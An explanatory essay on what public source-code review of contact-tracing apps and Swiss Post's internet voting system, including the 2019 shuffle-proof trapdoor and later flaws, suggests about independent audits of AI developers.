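# What Public Review of Contact-Tracing and Voting Code Shows About External Audits of AI Models

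## The claim that published code gets its flaws found

Source code is the text of a computer program as its developers write it. Most organisations keep theirs private, but some governments have published the source code of voting systems and of contact-tracing apps, which warned phone users during the COVID-19 pandemic if they had been near someone infected. These governments hoped that outsiders would find flaws before they did harm, and that the public would have grounds to trust the systems handling its votes and health data.

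Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar demand for outside review. In July 2026 Illinois enacted a law requiring annual independent audits of the largest AI developers, which the California and New York laws it drew on do not require, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits begin in 2028 and test whether a developer has followed the Act's rules on managing catastrophic risk. Auditors get access to all the materials they reasonably need, but the developer may make them work on its premises, forbid them to take notes or copies, and bind them to confidentiality. The developer then publishes their report with redactions.

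Companies have also made looser promises. Nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) in Paris on 9 November 2026. In it, developers promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA considers the declaration too weak.

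*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons to involve outsiders. They can check a developer's claims, and they can find problems that the developer missed or preferred not to look for. The paper also warns that badly designed scrutiny can create a false sense of security, and cites the auditors who failed to expose the fraud at the energy company Enron. Governments that published code sought much the same benefits and ran much the same risk, and outsiders have had access to their systems long enough for there to be a record of the results.

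### Raymond's claim and its limits

The usual argument for publishing code goes back to the programmer Eric Raymond. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (Raymond, 1997) set out to explain the success of Linux, an operating system that thousands of part-time volunteers built over the internet under the direction of Linus Torvalds. In the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, Raymond argued that given enough co-developers and beta-testers (people who try out early versions), "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone". He named this Linus's Law, and his shorter version of it became famous, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." A plainer name is the many-eyes claim, which holds that software open to many readers gets its flaws found and fixed.

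Raymond argued that each additional user stresses the program in a slightly different way, and each co-developer brings different tools and habits of thought. Adding people therefore raises the chance that one of them is equipped to understand even the hardest bug. The work also divides well, because people hunting bugs need to communicate with a coordinator but rarely with one another. In a chapter added in 2000, Raymond observed that users who cannot see the source code tend to report only surface symptoms.

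The evidence for this was indirect. Raymond argued that if the claim were false, a system as complex as Linux, with so many people altering it, should at some point have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs, and it had not. That is a reasonable argument about bugs that crash programs, since users notice crashes. It is much weaker for security flaws, because a flaw that lets a stranger read private files affects nobody until someone exploits it. An operating system could run for years with many such flaws.

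The contributors Raymond described were also self-selected. They used the software, cared enough to learn how it worked, and could often send back a fix. A government that publishes its voting code gets readers, but few of them run elections with it or want to develop it further. The Coding Horror blog post *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow* makes a related distinction between people who use a program and people who work on its code. Most users, even those who report bugs, never look at the code.

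People disagree somewhat about which part of debugging many eyes help with. Torvalds told Raymond that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge. *Open Source and Security*, a later chapter published by O'Reilly, rejects the many-eyes argument for security but accepts it for the work that follows once somebody has found the bug. If both are right, a crowd is most useful after a bug has been found, when the harder part of the work is already done.

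### How outsiders examine a program

Suppose a health ministry releases a contact-tracing app of a common type, described in *Digital Contact Tracing Apps* (2020), a brief from the think tank New America. Each phone broadcasts identifiers over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, and keeps a record of the phones that have been near it. The ministry promises that the app deletes every record after 21 days, but a programmer's mistake in the line that compares dates leaves some records on the phone permanently.

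The slip is in the source code. Before release, a tool called a compiler turns that code into a binary, the machine-readable program that phones run. The system also has server code, which runs on the ministry's computers and never reaches the phone. It might, for instance, receive the records of people who test positive. Someone could read every line of the app's code without learning how long the server keeps the data it receives.

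A researcher without the source code can reverse-engineer the app, working out what it does from the binary or from its behaviour. This is usually slower than reading the source, because compiling tends to strip out the names and comments that programmers use to explain the code. But the deletion slip might be quick to find this way, since the researcher could set the phone's clock forward a month and see which records remain.

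Even when the ministry has published the source, the app in the store may not have been built from it. Researchers can check this through build verification, which means compiling the published code and checking that the result matches the binary people are running. If nobody can do this, the ministry might publish a corrected version while the faulty one stays on millions of phones, and people reading the code would not know.

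The ministry can also pay for scrutiny. In a commissioned review, it hires named experts and gives them a defined scope. If the scope is two weeks on the app's encryption, the experts may do excellent work and never open the file that contains the flaw. A bug bounty is a standing offer of payment to anyone who reports a flaw that the ministry then confirms. Whoever finds a flaw, paid or not, must also decide when to make it public. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the ministry privately and publishes after an agreed time, perhaps 90 days, so that users can get the fix before attackers read about the flaw.

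### Six steps from publication to repair

The many-eyes claim sounds like a single proposition, but publication protects the app's users only if a whole series of things happens:

1. The ministry publishes the code that contains the slip.
2. Someone competent reads that code.
3. The reader recognises the slip as a flaw.
4. The reader may report it and, in time, publish it.
5. The ministry fixes it.
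6. The fix reaches the phones.

A system can have thousands of potential readers and still keep its flaws because the losses at each step multiply. If each of the six steps succeeded four times in five once the earlier ones had succeeded (an invented rate, for illustration), only about one flaw in four would end in a repair on users' phones (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26).

Published code can easily go unread because people assume that others are reading it. In Datamation's *The Myth of Open Source Security*, the security specialist John Viega writes that programmers look at source code mostly when they want to adapt a program or need to know that it meets their requirements. His example is the mailing-list program Mailman, whose users all assumed that someone else had audited the code, when nobody had. Broader studies of open-source software may or may not bear this out, but outsiders seem to have even less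 incentive to read a government app's code, since few have any reason to adapt it.

Reviewers need skill to recognize flaws. *Review by many eyes does not always prevent buggy code* points out that few people are qualified to judge some security code, such as implementations of basic cryptographic operations. Voting systems rely heavily on cryptography, so there may be only a few dozen useful reviewers, however many people download the code. The article also argues that private code is no safer, because even fewer people read it and they are more exposed to pressure from their superiors.

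Whether reviewers can report the flaws they find depends partly on the law. A government can attach conditions to its code that restrict what readers may publish, and a researcher who fears a lawsuit may not report flaws or even look for them. Anderljung and colleagues want legal protection for people who scrutinise AI models in good faith, because they expect reviewers without it to limit themselves to checklists.

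A flaw can keep doing damage after both it and its fix have been published. The O'Reilly chapter describes a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, that was spreading because "half the world" had done nothing about a weakness it knew it had. An app store can push an update to phones fairly quickly, but an electoral authority would find it harder to update a voting system it has already certified for a vote next month.

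### Trust and warranted trust

Governments wanted published code to build public trust as well as expose flaws. New America's brief argues that open development builds this trust by letting experts validate an app, and that contact-tracing apps are useless if people do not download them. A ministry therefore has a reason to want trust whether or not its app deserves it.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) offers a way to keep the two apart that also applies to ordinary software. On its account, trusting a system means accepting vulnerability to it in the belief that it will keep to a particular "contract", meaning a specified behaviour. Trust in general is too vague to assess. Someone may trust the ministry's app to delete old records but not to warn the right people. Trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted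 otherwise. Warranted trust therefore rests on evidence that the system does what people trust it to do.

Two people who install the app after the ministry has corrected the slip might both believe, correctly, that it deletes their records. One has read a report by a researcher who tested the deletion and checked the binary, and the other has seen the words "open source" on a poster. Only the first has warranted trust, because the report would have been different if the slip were still there, whereas the poster would have been the same. The first person need not be able to read code. It is enough that somebody else read it and that their findings can change people's minds.

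Surveys and download counts cannot distinguish between these two people. A survey records what people believe but not why. Download counts are an even less direct measure of belief, since people also install an app out of fear of the virus or because an employer told them to. More trust is also not always the right goal. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) recommends aiming for calibrated trust, which means avoiding both unwarranted trust and unwarranted distrust, such as distrust of a sound app because of a rumour. Publishing code could easily create unwarranted trust. The Coding Horror post quotes Viega's remark that many eyes are unlikely to make software more secure but likely to make people believe that it is.

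### What would count as evidence

The most persuasive evidence for publication would be a flaw that someone found using the published code after an earlier private review had missed it. The finder must have used the source code, not just noticed the flaw while running the app. The flaw must also have existed at the time of the private review, in a part of the program that was within the reviewers' scope. A bug in a file outside that scope shows a different failing, which is that the scope was too narrow.

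Much of the evidence people cite falls short of that standard. New America wrote in July 2020 that open source had led to the discovery and repair of "hundreds of security flaws", but it gave no source and didn't name the systems. Its one concrete example is India's app, Aarogya Setu, which turned out to have numerous security bugs that a private review by a well-known IT company had missed. Others found these bugs before the code was published, and the discovery put pressure on the authorities to open it. The example supports outside scrutiny, but it does little to support the claim that published code gets its flaws found.

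The Indian case also illustrates the larger difficulty of knowing what would have happened without publication. Publication made the difference only if the flaw would otherwise have stayed hidden, or stayed hidden for longer. Reverse engineering might have exposed it anyway, and so might a second private review with a better brief. A proper test would compare similar systems with published and unpublished code under otherwise equal scrutiny, but no such comparison exists for voting or contact tracing. There are only a handful of cases in which one can ask how the finder discovered the flaw and who had looked before. Counting discoveries could also understate the benefit of publication, because programmers who expect strangers to read their code may make fewer mistakes in the first place.

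A review that finds nothing is harder to interpret than one that finds a flaw. Suppose a program has a 50% chance of containing a serious flaw. If a thorough review would catch the flaw 80% of the time and reports nothing, that chance falls to about 17%. If the code is only posted on a website, where a casual reader would catch the flaw 10% of the time, the lack of reports lowers it only to about 47%. In both cases, outsiders see public code with no reported problems, and they can judge how hard people searched only if reviewers disclose what they examined and how. The Illinois Act requires auditors to describe their methods and the nature of the information they reviewed, though the developer may redact the published copy of the report. Members of the public who download code and find nothing have no such duty, and most leave no record of having looked.

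## Swiss Post's voting code in 2019

On 7 February 2019 Swiss Post, the national postal company, released the source code of an internet voting system that it wanted to offer to the whole Swiss electorate. The system had already passed certification, and experts had reviewed its security proofs. Less than five weeks later, researchers showed that someone running one of its servers could change votes and still produce a mathematical proof that the count was honest. This is strong evidence for publishing code, though several details complicate it.

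### The law, the vendor and the earlier reviews

Switzerland has run trials of internet voting since 2004. The cantons decide whether to offer it, and the federal government authorises its use. Under the rules described in the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Redesign and relaunch of trials* (2020), a canton could open internet voting to 30, 50 or 100 per cent of its voters, with stricter security requirements for larger shares. To include all voters, a canton needed a system with "complete verifiability", meaning that independent checks can detect manipulation at any point from the casting of a vote to the final count.

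In April 2017, the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, decided that providers of these systems would have to publish their source code, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019). The Chancellery then added this duty to its ordinance on electronic voting. Driza Maurer (2018), in *E-voting source code publication*, described the change as turning a good practice into a legal requirement. The ordinance required the code to be free and easy to obtain online. It also entitled anyone to examine, modify, compile and run the code "for ideational purposes" (roughly, for study rather than profit) and to publish studies of it.

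Swiss Post's software came from Scytl, a voting technology company founded in Barcelona in 2001. The two had been partners since 2015, according to Scytl's slides for the 2017 Swiss Cyber Storm conference. Version 1.0 of their system, sVote, had been in use since 2016. In early 2019, four cantons were running it, with approval to offer it to up to half of their voters. Version 2.1, proposed in 2018, was meant to be completely verifiable and open to all voters. The duty to publish therefore applied to version 2.1 but not to version 1.0, which people were already using to vote.

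Outside experts reviewed the design before the public did. Basin and Capkun audited the system's mathematical proofs between January and May 2017 and identified five points on which the proofs fell short of the Chancellery's requirements (*Review of Electronic Voting Protocols, Models and Proofs*, 2017). After Swiss Post and Scytl substantially revised their documents, the two professors concluded that the proofs conformed.

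The system was then certified under rules from 2013 that were already out of date, as researchers at the Bern University of Applied Sciences explained in SocietyByte's *Vulnerabilities discovered in Swiss Post’s e-voting system*. The rules required a provider to demonstrate that its system was verifiable. By the end of 2018, researchers had shown that the specification must also define each verification step so that independent experts can check that none is missing.

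### The access terms and the unofficial copy

Swiss Post put its voting code on GitLab, a code-sharing website, but only for people who accepted its *Electronic Voting Solution Source Code Access Agreement*. They had to register as private individuals, since the agreement excluded anyone acting as an employee or official. They could not share the code, and they had to report any flaw confidentially. The agreement also banned any action "intended to negatively affect the reputation" of the owners, so a researcher might reasonably have worried about publishing a serious flaw.

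Researchers could publish a flaw only after the owners had acknowledged their report and 45 days had passed since the last communication about it. This period was not long in itself, but every message restarted it, and the owners could set a longer one. Even someone who reported a flaw on the day of release and exchanged no further messages about it would have had to wait until about 24 March, the last day of the official hacking test. These terms were hard to reconcile with an ordinance that entitled anyone to publish studies. The current version of the ordinance, from 2022, rules out registration and explicitly allows people to publish what they find.

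Copies of the code soon circulated outside the official site. On 22 February Scytl (2019) responded to criticism of the cryptography based on these copies. It said that nobody could guarantee the copies were authentic, that the criticism rested mainly on misunderstandings, and that it would answer only comments made through the official channel. It added that no vulnerability had been found in the cryptographic protocols, which had "successfully passed the scrutiny" of outside experts.

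Eighteen days later, on 12 March, *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019) described a way to alter votes undetectably. Sarah Jamie Lewis worked at the Open Privacy Research Society in Canada, Olivier Pereira at UCLouvain in Belgium and Vanessa Teague at the University of Melbourne. They had downloaded an unofficial copy of the code, which researchers with official access had confirmed was genuine. Open Privacy explained in *Reseach into Cryptographic Vulnerabilities impacting the Swiss Post / Scytl e-voting System* that using a leaked version let the team publish "without the risk of being silenced". The team still agreed with the Chancellery and Swiss Post on when to go public, which was a form of coordinated disclosure, although they had not signed up to any such arrangement.

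Thomas Haines of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology and Rolf Haenni of the Bern University of Applied Sciences had also found the same flaw independently.

### What the system had to prove

Before an election, each sVote voter received a sheet by post with a secret code for every possible answer. The voter chose an answer on a web page, and the system sent back a code. In a check known as individual verifiability, the voter compared this code with the one for that answer on the sheet. If they matched, the voter could conclude that the voting client (the software on their own device) had not altered the vote.

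The votes then had to be counted without revealing who had cast them. Four mix servers in turn shuffled the list of encrypted votes and re-encrypted each vote so that it looked different. This is possible because the encryption method adds a random number, so the same vote can have a vast number of encrypted forms. Nobody who compares the lists going into and out of a server can match one vote to another, which protects secrecy, but they also cannot see whether the server has replaced some of the votes with its own.

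Each server therefore had to prove that its output list contained exactly the votes it had received, without revealing the order of the shuffle. It did this with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that lets a checker confirm that a statement is true without learning anything else. The servers also had to prove that they had decrypted the votes correctly. Checking these proofs is the core of universal verifiability, which Swiss Post compared to recounting paper ballots. The ordinance required the guarantee to hold as long as at least one of the server-side components was honest.

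### The trapdoor

The shuffle proof followed a published design by the cryptographers Stephanie Bayer and Jens Groth. The flaw was in how Scytl generated some of the numbers the proof depends on. Lewis and her co-authors had no complaint about the design.

During the proof, a server must commit to certain values before it learns which questions it will have to answer about them. A commitment works rather like a sealed envelope, because it hides the value inside but also prevents the sender from changing it later. For a single value a, the commitment is

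C = h^r · g^a mod p

where p is a large prime number, h and g are public numbers called generators, and r is a random number that hides a. The powers of h repeat after q steps, so exponents can be reduced modulo q. To open the envelope, the server reveals a and r, and anyone can recompute C.

The server is bound to its value only if nobody knows the exponent x for which g = h^x. Someone who knows x can open the same commitment to a different value a′ by using

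r′ = r + x(a − a′) mod q

To see why, replace g with h^x:

h^r′ · g^a′ = h^(r + xa − xa′) · h^(xa′) = h^(r + xa) = h^r · g^a = C

An example with small numbers shows how the trick works. Take p = 23, q = 11, h = 2 and x = 3, so that g = 2³ = 8. A server commits to a = 4 with r = 5. The commitment is 2⁵ · 8⁴ = 2¹⁷, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23, so C = 18. To claim later that it committed to 7, the server computes r′ = 5 + 3(4 − 7) = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. Then 2⁷ · 8⁷ = 2²⁸, which also leaves 18, so a checker who receives a′ = 7 and r′ = 7 sees a valid opening.

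With numbers this small, anyone could find x by trying all eleven exponents. In sVote, p had 2,048 bits, or about 617 decimal digits, and no known method could recover x from h and g in any reasonable time. But whoever creates g by first choosing an exponent already knows that exponent. Scytl's function for producing a random generator worked this way, picking a random exponent and raising a fixed base to that power. Each mix server generated its own numbers with this method, and the security of the proof depended on the server then erasing the exponents, which no auditor could confirm.

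Cryptographers call such secret knowledge a trapdoor. A server that kept it could commit to a genuine shuffle and later reopen the commitment to something that was not a shuffle, with one vote appearing twice and another missing. In an example adapted from the report, four people vote, two for Anna, one for Bruno and one for Clara. The first server replaces one of Anna's votes with a second copy of Bruno's, and Bruno wins. The researchers attached to their report a fake proof of this kind that passed verification, and encouraged the public to check it.

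Scytl had published a formal proof of security, and Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to think it contained an error. The proof assumed that the shuffle was sound and did not model how the generators were made, so someone could have checked every line and still missed the trapdoor. The researchers saw no evidence that anyone had introduced the trapdoor deliberately. They thought it looked like the work of well-intentioned people who did not fully understand the cryptography, although they noted that a saboteur would also want it to look that way.

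Swiss Post and Scytl fixed this by generating g with a public method, taken from an American federal standard, that prevents anyone from building g from a secret exponent. The method feeds a public text, such as the name of the election, into a hash function (a procedure that turns any input into an unpredictable but repeatable number) and raises the result to a fixed power to obtain a valid generator. In the small example that power is 2. If the hash were 10, g would be 10² = 100, which is 8 modulo 23. This is the same g as before, but nobody chose x = 3 to get it. With a prime of realistic size, nobody could work out x afterwards either. Auditors have to check in every audit that g was generated this way, because a server could otherwise skip the method and use a number it had prepared.

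*How not to prove your election outcome*, a fuller paper by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, reports that they had since been told the program already contained code for generating the numbers properly. The program did not use that code for this purpose, and as far as they knew, none of the official audits had found this.

### The incomplete hash

As the official hacking test was ending, the same team announced another flaw, this time in how sVote generated the challenges in its zero-knowledge proofs. Swissinfo reported the flaw in *Additional flaw found in Swiss Post e-voting system*.

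Many such proofs are designed as an exchange in which the prover sends an opening message, the checker replies with a random challenge, and the prover answers it. A lying prover will almost certainly fail because it cannot predict the challenge. A voting system cannot hold a live exchange with everyone who may want to check the result, so the prover computes the challenge by hashing its opening message. This shortcut, the Fiat–Shamir transform, is safe in a system like sVote only if the hash also covers the whole statement being proved. If the hash leaves out part of the statement, a lying prover can compute the challenge first and then choose that part to fit.

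In sVote the voting client sent an encrypted vote, E, along with encrypted data from which the servers worked out the voter's return codes. To show that the two matched, it had to prove, among other things, that another number F was equal to E^k. Here k is a secret key belonging to the voter's card, and K = h^k is its public counterpart. (E and F are really pairs of numbers, but the argument is the same for each member of the pair.) An honest client proceeds as follows:

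1. It picks a random number u and computes B₁ = h^u and B₂ = E^u.
2. It computes the challenge c by hashing K, F, B₁ and B₂.
3. It computes the answer z = u + ck.

The checker confirms that h^z = B₁ · K^c and that E^z = B₂ · F^c. The hash in step 2 omits the encrypted vote E, so a cheating client can choose E last. It first chooses F to match the answer the voter wanted, picks any B₂, and computes c and z. It then sets E = (B₂ · F^c)^(1/z), which solves the second equation, so that check succeeds.

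The voter receives the right codes and confirms the vote. When the servers later decrypt E, they get a meaningless number and discard it. The client cannot substitute another vote this way, but it has access to the voter's choice, so it could destroy only the votes for one side.

The proofs of decryption had a similar omission, which let a dishonest mix server claim that a vote had decrypted to something other than its true content, though the false result would again probably be nonsense. Including every part of the statement in the hash fixes both problems. The *Addendum to How not to prove your election outcome* reports that Swiss Post and Scytl confirmed the client attack and established that it affected individual verifiability in the system already in use.

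Haines and colleagues also described how a cheating client and a single cheating server could together change a vote and still show the voter the expected codes, if someone had rigged the numbers representing the answers. The team generated suitable numbers in a few hours on an ordinary laptop. Some of the errors led to no known attack. For example, one hash function gave the same output for the inputs 31 and 7 as for 3 and 17.

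### How practical the attacks were

The attacks through the trapdoor and the incomplete hash differ in who has to cheat, what else they need and whether anyone would notice.

| Attack | Who cheats | What else is needed | Effect | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoor, first mix server | Whoever controls the server | The secret exponents, and the random numbers used to encrypt some votes | Replaces those votes with others | None in the audit |
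| Trapdoor, last mix server | Whoever controls the server | The secret exponents, and election settings that suit the attack | Switches votes between options | None in the audit |
| Incomplete hash, decryption | Whoever controls a mix server | The random numbers used to encrypt the targeted votes | Turns votes into nonsense | Invalid votes in the count |
| Incomplete hash, voting client | Whoever controls the voter's client | Nothing more | Turns the vote into nonsense while the voter sees the right codes | Invalid votes in the count |

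An attacker might get the random numbers by compromising voters' devices or by exploiting a poor random number generator like one that affected Norway's internet voting system.

Swiss Post acknowledged in *Error in the source code discovered and rectified* that the trapdoor could allow undetectable manipulation. But it said an attacker would need control of its secured infrastructure and help from several insiders with specialist knowledge. It also pointed out that nobody had used version 2.1 in a real vote. Scytl called the attacks "highly unlikely – not to say impossible – to perform", according to iTnews' *E-voting vendor Scytl criticises researchers that found vulnerability*. Lewis replied that Scytl had a conflict of interest in judging the risk.

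The shuffle proof existed to protect the count from the people running the servers. Swiss Post was right that a stranger on the internet could not simply use the trapdoor, but its answer did not address the risk from these insiders. If everyone could trust them, the system would hardly need the proof. The Chancellery took a similar view, at least in law, and concluded that the system did not meet the ordinance's requirements.

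The client attack needed no insiders, and Swiss Post answered it differently. It said that the flaw would produce invalid votes, which would always show up at decryption, and that it could therefore rule out manipulation in past votes. This seems a reasonable argument about that particular flaw. Haines and colleagues agreed that people would probably notice something was wrong in the case of the dishonest mix server, even though the formal verification would pass. But they thought anyone who did not already know about the flaw would struggle to find the cause, especially without breaking the secrecy of some votes.

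### The official intrusion test

While researchers were reading the code, Swiss Post was running a public intrusion test with the federal government and the cantons. From 25 February to 24 March 2019, anyone who registered could attack a running copy of the system. According to electoralpractice.ch's *2019 developments in Swiss internet voting* (2019), the test aimed to confirm that the system was fit for up to 100 per cent of voters. Payments ranged from 100 Swiss francs for a minor improvement to 50,000 for a way to manipulate votes undetected.

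People from 137 countries registered for the test, but few of them submitted findings. PortSwigger's *Researchers discovered 16 'minor' vulnerabilities in controversial online voting system* gives figures from the company that oversaw the test. Of the 3,186 people who registered, 822 requested voting cards and 80 submitted findings. The organisers confirmed 16 of the 173 findings, all in the lowest category, which covers failures of best practice. Nobody broke into the electronic ballot box or changed a vote.

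By 29 March, readers of the source code had submitted 84 findings, according to Swiss Post's *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019). The company accepted 28, of which 25 were suggestions for improvement and three were critical.

The two exercises covered different attacks. Participants in the intrusion test attacked from outside, whereas the trapdoor attack starts with a dishonest mix server. According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019*, the rules offered no payment for attacking voters' own devices or tricking staff, but promised one for breaking individual verifiability without the voter noticing. The client attack comes close to that last description, but it was not among the test's confirmed findings.

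The comparison is not controlled. Different people with different skills took part, and those in the intrusion test could also read the code. But if Swiss Post had run the test without releasing the code and its documentation, it could have truthfully announced that thousands of hackers had failed to change a single vote, even though the system had all three critical flaws.

According to PortSwigger's *Until we can get beyond foolish publicity stunts*, Lewis, Pereira and Teague did not take part in the intrusion test, although official statements sometimes described the discoveries as results of it. Swiss Post still paid a bounty, and Lewis donated her share of 2,500 francs to Open Privacy.

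### What happened to the 2019 votes

On 12 March the Chancellery said the flaw did not affect the system already in use. It told Swiss Post to improve its security processes and to reconsider the conditions for accessing the code, and it promised to review its own certification procedures. Swiss Post planned to include the fix in its next regular release.

The client attack changed this because it affected version 1.0, which Thurgau, Neuchâtel, Fribourg and Basel-Stadt had been using. On 29 March Swiss Post suspended the system and announced that it would not offer it for the 19 May votes. The Chancellery then commissioned independent reviews of version 1.0 from experts including Pereira, Teague and members of the Bern group. The reviewers found more vulnerabilities, and in July Swiss Post abandoned that version.

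Swiss Post's system was also not used in the federal elections in October. The canton of Geneva, the only other provider, had closed its own system in June. It had decided in 2018 to stop developing the system because it did not want to build and finance something so complex alone. Switzerland was therefore left with no internet voting, but the code findings explain only the absence of Swiss Post's system.

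The researchers' disclosures were only part of the reason the Federal Council dropped its plan to make internet voting a standard voting method alongside the ballot box and the post. Open Privacy says that the government cited the disclosures. In its 2020 report, the Swiss Federal Chancellery instead emphasises that most cantons and parties supported internet voting in principle, but that even the parties in favour thought it was too soon.

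### Whether the duty to publish made the difference

Haines and colleagues wrote that the problems "have been found thanks to" the ordinance. The timing supports this, since three sets of researchers found the trapdoor within five weeks of the release, after an expert audit and a certification process had passed the system. The Chancellery concluded in 2020 that its existing controls had not detected the flaws and had not been effective enough.

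Version 1.0 gives further support. It contained the incomplete hash, and the law did not require its publication. Four cantons used it in binding votes, and nobody reported the flaw until after researchers had found it in the newer, published version. Similarly, the same vendor's system in New South Wales turned out to have the trapdoor flaw too. Neither case is a proper experiment, because nobody knows how closely outsiders had examined those systems before 2019.

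Swiss Post's own account complicates the claim. It said that someone had already identified the trapdoor error in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it. Two days later, Scytl (2019) disputed this in a statement about "misinterpretation" in Swiss Post's press release. If Swiss Post was right, private review had found the flaw, but nobody made sure that the repair was complete. Publication would then deserve credit for exposing the incomplete repair, which is also valuable, but not for discovering the flaw. If Scytl was right, the case for publication is stronger. The researchers found that correct code existed but was not in use, which would fit an unfinished repair but does not settle the dispute.

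The Bern researchers also argued that the serious flaws were already visible in the specification, the document that describes how the system should work, and that the source code played a subordinate role. The ordinance required providers to publish both. Their argument implies that releasing only the code would have made the flaws harder to find, while releasing only the specification might have had much the same result as releasing both. The code was still useful for proving that the flaws were real. Scytl had dismissed its critics as confused three weeks earlier, but it could hardly do so once fake proofs passed verification in its own software.

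The legal duty also worked partly because people bypassed the access terms Swiss Post had attached to the code. Lewis, Pereira and Teague were unwilling to accept those terms and might not have examined the code at all without the unofficial copy, though Haines and Haenni could still have reported the trapdoor. The terms would probably not have hidden that flaw forever, but they could have delayed its publication until after the intrusion test and perhaps until after the vote in May.

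It is harder to know whether the state could have got the same result by hiring the right people. The trapdoor was apparently not difficult for a specialist to spot, since three sets of researchers found it quickly. Reviews that the Chancellery later commissioned also found more flaws in version 1.0. A private review by any of these experts in 2018 might well have caught the trapdoor if its scope had included the generators. But the authorities would have had to know whom to choose and what to ask, and in 2017 they had chosen two respected professors and asked about the proofs. Publication allowed other specialists to volunteer and decide where to look. Even they covered little of the system, and Haines and colleagues said that they had inspected "only a small fraction" of the code.

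## Swiss internet voting since 2021

Switzerland restarted internet voting with much more outside scrutiny than in 2019. Swiss Post bought the rights to Scytl's source code in spring 2020, took over development, and began publishing the revised system in stages in 2021. In March 2023 the Federal Council authorised trials in Basel-Stadt, St. Gallen and Thurgau, which began that summer. Outside researchers have found many flaws in the new system, including a way to break vote secrecy that they reported before the system was used in a real vote. Despite this scrutiny, Basel-Stadt lost 2,048 votes in March 2026, apparently because of a problem with USB sticks.

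### The new rules

The ordinance in force since July 2022 requires the cantons to make sure that the system's source code is public. *Examination of the Swiss Internet voting system* (Adamiste, 2026) quotes the full list of required documents, which also includes the specifications, instructions for compiling and running the system, documents on how staff operate and secure it, and descriptions of known flaws. The cantons must also provide evidence that the programs in use come from the published source code, so the law now requires the groundwork for build verification. They may leave out widely used third-party software, such as operating systems and databases, and documents that freedom-of-information or data protection law exempts.

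The access terms are much looser than in 2019. According to Swiss Post's *FAQ*, anyone may compile, change and share the code without registering. Researchers can also publish the flaws they find, but Swiss Post asks for up to 90 days to analyse reports of flaws rated high or critical first.

Swiss Post also runs a permanent bug bounty on the platform YesWeHack. Under the rules posted there, it pays €70,000 to €230,000 for a way to manipulate votes without voters or the system detecting it. It pays €40,000 to €50,000 for breaking vote secrecy on the servers and €30,000 to €40,000 for making a stored vote impossible to decrypt. Rewards for ordinary flaws in the source code start at €1,500. The rules exclude physical attacks, phishing and tricking staff. They also exclude attacks that go beyond the ordinance's assumptions about who or what can be trusted, such as an attack that works only if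 all four of the components that jointly process the votes are compromised.

For a few weeks each summer, Swiss Post also runs a public intrusion test on a copy of the system and promises to treat attacks within the rules as authorised access under Swiss criminal law. The Federal Chancellery (Bundeskanzlei) commissions examinations of the system and its operation and publishes the reports. Each body involved also assesses the risks in its own area, as the Chancellery explains in its own assessment (Bundeskanzlei, 2026). The Chancellery relies on these assessments when a canton applies to use the system.

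### A ballot box for one voter

As of March 2026, the largest reward in the bounty programme was €40,000, the same amount Swiss Post paid Cortier, Debant and Gaudry, three researchers at the LORIA laboratory in Nancy, France. Their paper, *A privacy attack on the SwissPost e-voting system*, described how dishonest insiders could learn the vote of anyone they chose.

The system encrypts votes in such a way that four control components have to cooperate to decrypt them. In simplified form, an encrypted vote m is a pair of numbers,

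g^r and m · P^r

where r is a random number and P is the public key. The secret key is the sum of four parts, so P = g^(k₁ + k₂ + k₃ + k₄). The first three components hold k₁, k₂ and k₃. An electoral board keeps k₄ and gives it to the fourth component only after auditors have checked the data. Each component shuffles the votes and removes its own layer of encryption by dividing the second number by g^r raised to the power of its part of the key. After all four have done this only m is left, and the shuffling has separated it from the voter's name. The ordinance requires votes to stay secret as long as at least one of the four components is honest.

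Two practical decisions undermined this protection. To keep the components simple and fast, the designers did not have them check one another's work. They left that to the auditors, who looked at the data only before the first component and around the fourth. The system also processed many ballot boxes at once, because cantons publish results for small areas. An attacker who controlled the voting server and three of the components could exploit both:

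1. The first component receives, say, three genuine ballot boxes. It adds a fourth that contains only Alice's encrypted vote.
2. The second component is honest. It shuffles and partly decrypts all four boxes, because nothing tells it that one of them is fake.
3. The third component does the same, then removes the fake box before the auditors see the data.
4. The auditors find three correct boxes and approve the release of k₄. The fourth component uses it to decrypt the three boxes for the official result and Alice's vote for the attacker.

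Shuffling a box that contains only one vote does not hide who cast it. The voting server can link Alice to her encrypted vote, so the attacker learns her choice. The attacker could do the same to other voters by adding a box for each one. The official count would still be correct.

Like the 2019 trapdoor, this attack needed dishonest insiders. The system was supposed to withstand them, and experts had already written formal proofs that it did. The proofs covered only one election with one ballot box, so they could not reveal an attack that depends on adding another ballot box.

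The three researchers reported the flaw confidentially. Swiss Post acknowledged it, made it public and said it would patch the system. Cortier and colleagues recommended a more robust fix, in which the components themselves check that they are decrypting a valid shuffle of the original votes.

This is good evidence for publication, since outsiders caught a serious flaw that formal analysis had missed, and did so while no real votes were at risk. It is weaker evidence for publishing source code in particular, because the flaw was in the protocol's design.

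### What the bounty programme turned up

By 11 March 2026 the programme had received 396 reports, and the average reward was about €2,087. Netzwoche's *Ethische Hacker finden 6 Bugs im E-Voting-System der Post* (2026) puts the total paid in earlier rounds at about €246,000 as of 7 July 2026. If both figures cover the same payments, Swiss Post had rewarded about 118 reports, or three in ten.

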